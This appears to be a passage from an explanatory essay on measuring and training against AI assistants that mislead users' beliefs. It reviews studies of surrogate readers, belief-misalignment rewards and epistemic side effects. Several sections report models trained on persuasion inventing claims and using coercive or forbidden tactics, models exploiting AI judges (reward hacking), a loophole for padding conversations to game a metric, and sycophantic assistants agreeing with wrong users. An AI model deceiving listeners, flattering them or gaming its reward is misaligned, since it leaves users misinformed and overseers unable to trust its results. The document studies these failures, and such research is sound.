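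A user model can also predict the average credence correctly and still misestimate the average harm. Suppose half of all buyers believe the "clear" and lower their credence from 0.2 to 0.053, while the others ignore it and stay at 0.2, much like the two groups that Moore and colleagues found. The average harm is 0.011. A model that predicted the average credence of 0.126 for everyone would estimate the harm at only 0.005, because squaring gives extra weight to large errors.

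Random errors in the estimated credences instead raise the Brier score. If a language model's guesses scatter around the buyers' real credences with a typical error of 20 percentage points, they add 0.2² = 0.04 to the score, almost twice the harm to a naive Bayesian. Random errors in people's own ratings matter less because they cancel out on average when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, provided they are equally large before and after the conversation.

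The wrong user model can make a benefit look like a harm. For example, repeating the mechanic's report helps buyers who move their beliefs halfway with each message but harms buyers who give each message full weight.

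## Can an assistant be trained to avoid this harm?

A measure of harm can also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward is the negative of the user's expected loss, the assistant should learn to leave users with better beliefs. But training will also favour any reply that scores well only because the user model is wrong.

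### Rewarding a text for the forecasts it leads to

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to write paragraphs that give readers calibrated forecasts. They took trivia questions with known answers and had another model turn each question into a request for a paragraph on the subject.

The first stage of training teaches the model to state its confidence:

1. The model writes eight paragraphs in response to the same request.
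2. Claude 2, a larger model, merges them into one summary and gives each claim a confidence based on how many of the eight contain it. A claim that appears in six of them might get 75%.
3. The model learns to imitate 10,000 of these summaries, so that it can write one directly.

If the model makes the same mistake in all eight paragraphs, the summary will state the mistake with full confidence. The second stage can correct this, because its reward depends on the right answer:

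1. The model writes a paragraph.
2. A surrogate reader, which is a pair of language models standing in for the human reader, sees the paragraph and the original question. One model lists the possible answers that the paragraph offers, and the other gives each answer a probability.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.
4. Training makes paragraphs with higher rewards more likely.

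The reward is −0.29 if the surrogate gives the right answer a probability of 0.75, and −1.61 if it gives it 0.2. Band and colleagues count any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so the reward can't fall below −9.2. They subtract a penalty if the probabilities don't add up to 1, since the surrogate could otherwise give every answer a high probability. They also penalise the model for drifting too far from its first-stage version.

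Training on Claude's forecasts taught the surrogate to read. Claude was told to ignore anything it already knew about the answer, so its forecasts depended on what the paragraph said.

The table compares the result with a version of Llama 2 7B trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers without stating its confidence. Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error. For the questions, accuracy is how often the reader's top answer was right. Calibration error here is the average unsquared gap between confidence and accuracy.

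| Test | Reader | Trained for correctness | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Claude | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| Trivia | People | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Science exams | Claude | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | Claude | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Claims in biographies | Claude | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

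The model trained for correctness gives every answer without qualification, so a literal reader is always certain and the calibration error equals the error rate. Most of the improvement on trivia therefore comes from stating any sensible level of confidence, which the model learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning then improved both calibration and accuracy.

The results with people are encouraging but limited. Of 117 applicants, 15 passed two rounds of screening, and the researchers later removed five who often disagreed with Claude. The readers were told to take each paragraph literally, and they could see the right answer. The test therefore shows that people can find the confidence stated in a paragraph, but not that they would adopt it. Even after the screening, people's readings of the confidence had a correlation of only 0.63 with Claude's, compared with 0.89 between one person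 and another.

Two methods produce more detailed statements of confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) notes that earlier researchers added the Brier score to a reward for correct answers, but mostly for short answers with a single confidence level. It trains a model to give a confidence level for each claim in a longer text, and separates this from accuracy training because the two interfere when combined. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead rewrites a finished answer with hedging phrases that match a corrected estimate of the model's confidence. A group of language models judges how confident the new wording sounds, so this method also depends on a surrogate reader.

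### Penalising a seller for the buyer's false beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model on whole conversations from their house-selling task, in which the model plays the seller and another language model plays the buyer. Afterward, a language model rates how well the seller did and estimates what the buyer believed about the house before and after the conversation. The researchers tried rewarding success at the task, low belief misalignment (the buyer's movement away from the truth), or both. They used several training algorithms, including KTO and PPO.

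| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama 8B | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Instruction-tuned Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Llama 8B, imitating a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, KTO for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 8B, KTO for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B, PPO for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The main result is in the last row, where belief misalignment is 78% lower than for the instruction-tuned model of the same size. Simply telling a larger model to be truthful worked badly.

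Abdulhai and colleagues say that this came without a significant sacrifice in task performance, but the task reward is a quarter lower. Some loss is unavoidable, because a buyer who wants a quiet street is less likely to be interested in a house on a noisy one if the seller is honest about the noise. Honesty may not explain the whole loss, though, since the model trained with KTO only for task reward also scored 0.40. Imitating filtered dialogues looks like a better option, because it halved belief misalignment with almost no loss of task reward.

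It is hard to tell from these scores whether the trained seller did less harm or left buyers better informed. The original measure is negative when the buyer ends up closer to the truth, but the reported scores run from 0 to 1. If the conversion is linear, 0.5 means no change in the buyer's accuracy, and 0.11 means the buyer learned a lot.

### Rewarding an agent for what people can do afterwards

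Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2022), in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, start from an older problem in AI safety. A robot with an incomplete goal may do damage that the goal doesn't mention, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. They point out that it can damage people's beliefs in the same way, for example by moving something without telling anyone. Their remedy is to add a term to the robot's reward when it finishes its task:

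final reward = α₁ × task reward + γα₂ × average of V(h, s)

Here s is the state the robot leaves the world in, and h is everything the person has observed. V(h, s) is the payoff the person can then expect. It depends on h because the person acts on what they have observed, and on s because the results of those actions depend on the actual state of the world. The average is over the goals the person might have. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much each part counts, and γ discounts later rewards.

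In the car example, h is the assistant's message and s is the condition of the gearbox. At the original prices, a naive buyer gains 200 on average from an assistant that always says "clear" and 600 from one that relays the report. The extra term therefore favours honesty by 400 times its weight.

Klassen and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooked a meal before a person came in. The person hadn't watched the robot and couldn't see inside closed cupboards. An ordinary robot put everything it had used into the nearest cupboard, so a person looking for the dishes wasted 7 points of effort. If the person checked only one cupboard, they never found the dishes. The robot with the extra term used 4 points of its own effort to put everything back where the person expected it. In another test, it took a longer route to avoid knocking over a "wet floor" sign. Without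 the sign, the person would have thought the floor was dry and slipped.

In the last test, a cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the person sees the food, eats it and gets ill, so the robot closes the door. This protects the person by keeping them from learning something true. The robot in the simulation can't explain that the food is bad, but concealing a fact might also be easier than explaining it for an assistant that can talk. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can't directly penalise false beliefs, only beliefs that lower the person's payoff. They also wrote the person's behaviour by hand, which is practical when the person is in a kitchen with two cupboards but not when they are asking about their health.

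The three methods fill in the template for harm differently:

| Choice | Band and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues | Klassen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| User model | Surrogate reader that imitates Claude's forecasts | Language model that guesses the buyer's beliefs | Hand-written behaviour for each possible goal |
| Loss | Log loss | Plain distance from the truth | Payoff that the person misses |
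| Baseline | None | The buyer's beliefs before the conversation | None, or a chosen reference state |
| Standard of truth | Trivia answer key | Features of an invented house | State of the simulated kitchen |

A missing baseline matters less in training than in evaluation. The baseline is the user's loss if the assistant stays silent, which is the same whatever the assistant says, so subtracting it would lower every score equally and leave the best policy unchanged. A baseline does matter if the agent should avoid harm without also trying to help, which is why Klassen and colleagues offer the reference state as an option.

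### Failures that researchers have observed

The clearest evidence that an assistant can suit a simulated user but not real people comes from an experiment on general helpfulness. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. The other had also been trained on real people's messages to chatbots. Language models scored the conversations for quality.

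The assistant that practised with the role-playing model scored steadily higher during training. But when 283 people tried the assistants, they preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant that had practised with the more realistic simulator 58% of the time. Using a larger role-playing model didn't help. In a separate test on real users' requests, the two trained assistants did about equally well on mathematics and coding. They differed most on creative writing, where success depends more on how the user responds.

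Simulated users can be useful even when they are imperfect. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant learned from simulated users how to ask what someone wants, and some of its strategies also worked with people. However, people answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, which the simulation's simple model of impatience did not predict.

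In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) show what a model may learn if its reward depends only on a simulated listener's credence. Their model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and has a fixed list of evidence. Another language model plays a juror and reports a probability of convicting after each of three speeches. The reward is the rise in that probability.

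When the juror's belief started at 10%, training the smaller of two prosecutor models increased the average rise in that belief from 49 to 86 percentage points. The model went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six, and it began to make direct demands, such as urging the juror to update its belief. Such demands may work better on a language model that has to report a number than on a human juror, but the experiment didn't include any people. The trained models also invented more claims in the house-selling task, which wasn't part of their training.

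A reward for true beliefs would discourage invented claims that mislead the listener. But it would still encourage invented evidence that leads to the right answer, like the lie that corrects a buyer who gives evidence too little weight.

Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies. Explaining to the model which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued, and the model sometimes used a tactic it had just identified as forbidden in its reasoning. Training the model to recognise invented claims made it almost perfect at spotting them, but it still used forbidden tactics as often as before.

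A penalty of 0.3 for each type of forbidden tactic worked best. This resembles minimising loss under a rule of honesty, except that it penalises dishonesty instead of banning it. It reduced the number of forbidden tactics by 55% to 57%, but the models became only about a quarter more persuasive than before training. Models that had first imitated honest speeches by GPT-5.4-mini did better, using 60% to 72% fewer forbidden tactics and becoming 31% to 49% more persuasive. The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion of the facts.

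Models can also learn to exploit an AI that judges their answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that exploiting the judge became the main thing a model learned in ordinary training with an AI judge. The paper's remedy is to train a second model to criticise the first one's answers.

A milder side effect appeared in the biographies that Band and colleagues tested. Their models made more true but imprecise claims, which raised accuracy because every correct claim counted equally. A reader of such a biography may be well calibrated but learn little about the person.

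### Failures that follow from the design

Other problems are predictable from how the rewards work, but these experiments could not or did not test for them.

The most general problem is using the same judge for training and testing. Suppose an assistant can phrase its answer about the gearbox in 100 ways, all equally good for real buyers. A surrogate reader estimates the Brier score that each phrasing will lead to, with random errors of typically 0.02. The phrasing that looks best will seem about 0.05 better than average, because the largest of 100 random errors is usually about 2.5 times the typical one. This apparent improvement is most of the 0.069 improvement from the mechanic's report, but none of it is real. Testing with the same surrogate will show it again if the surrogate repeats its errors. If the phrasings' true scores vary as much as the surrogate's errors, about half of the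 apparent improvement will be real.

Abdulhai and colleagues used the same measure, based on beliefs guessed by a language model, as the training reward and to evaluate the result. Wei and colleagues used one model to play the juror, identify forbidden tactics for the training penalty, and count those tactics in the test. Neither experiment shows how much of the improvement would remain with a different judge. Suh and colleagues avoided this problem by using other language models as judges in their automatic test and by also asking people.

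Belief misalignment also has a loophole. It divides the change in the buyer's beliefs by the number of statements the seller makes, so a seller could lower its penalty by padding the conversation. A seller who leaves the buyer wrong about two more features scores 0.5 after four statements but only 0.25 after eight.

The training task may also have been too narrow. The researchers varied what the buyer wanted and how the seller behaved, but the house seems to have had the same five features throughout. If so, a model could score well by learning to describe that one house, without learning to be honest about others.

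Belief misalignment is not a proper scoring rule, so it would also reward false certainty if the assistant were unsure of the facts. The house-selling experiment couldn't reveal this problem because the seller knew the facts.

The reward that Band and colleagues used has a much smaller flaw of the same kind, which is unlikely to matter. Because they limit the penalty for a confident mistake, the model earns slightly more reward on average by claiming certainty about any answer that is more than about 99.97% likely to be right.

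A more serious limitation is that a reward based on the truth requires questions with known answers. The model trained by Band and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.108 on trivia, about twice that on science exams and three times that on biomedical questions. All of these tests had answer keys too, so they can't show how the model would express confidence about whether to change careers, or about an open scientific question. Band and colleagues suggest collecting questions that better represent real decisions, but someone would still need to know the answers.

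### Training on what users approve of

The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's replies and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. This doesn't require a model of the user's beliefs or a set of known correct answers. But a false answer gets the same reward as a true one if people like both equally.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which often includes this kind of feedback. In the house-selling task, belief misalignment rose from 0.20 to 0.67 for the larger Llama model and from 0.37 to 0.49 for the smaller one. When the models gave nutrition advice, misalignment fell from 0.52 to 0.33 and from 0.44 to 0.13. Tuning may have made the models better at whatever the conversation seemed to require, whether selling a house or giving accurate advice. The comparison can't separate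 the effect of human approval from the rest of the tuning.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared accuracy with approval more directly. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and a baseline version had no special instructions. A "soft" sycophantic version was supportive and criticised only gently, while a "hard" one agreed with users even when they were wrong.

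The researchers first measured accuracy on standard tests, including one in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or different answer. They then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the versions and rate it on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher people rated each version than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

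| Version | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | | |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the objective version less than the baseline, by 0.52 points. Training on these ratings would steer an assistant away from the version that best resisted pressure. It would do little to make the assistant more sycophantic than the baseline, because neither sycophantic version was rated significantly better. But it would also do little to prevent this, since people rated the baseline and the hard sycophantic version about equally, even though the baseline was right 60% of the time under pressure and the hard sycophantic version only 9%.

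Roughly 37% of discussions changed people's opinions, with little difference between versions. People became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline, but the overall difference between versions was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. It is unclear whether losing confidence was good for them, because the policy questions have no right answer to check their confidence against.

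Another 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference in final quality between versions. A language model graded the emails, and they may have been too easy to write for better feedback to make a difference.

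The study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Its accuracy scores come from tests with simulated users and its approval ratings from discussions of policy, so nobody rated an assistant after learning that it had misled them. Nobody trained a model on the ratings, either. The instructions changed both the assistant's warmth and its willingness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain can't tell which of these people were reacting to. If it was warmth, developers could train an assistant to disagree more kindly without making it less accurate. If people dislike being contradicted even kindly, an assistant that protects their beliefs will get lower ratings than one that doesn't.
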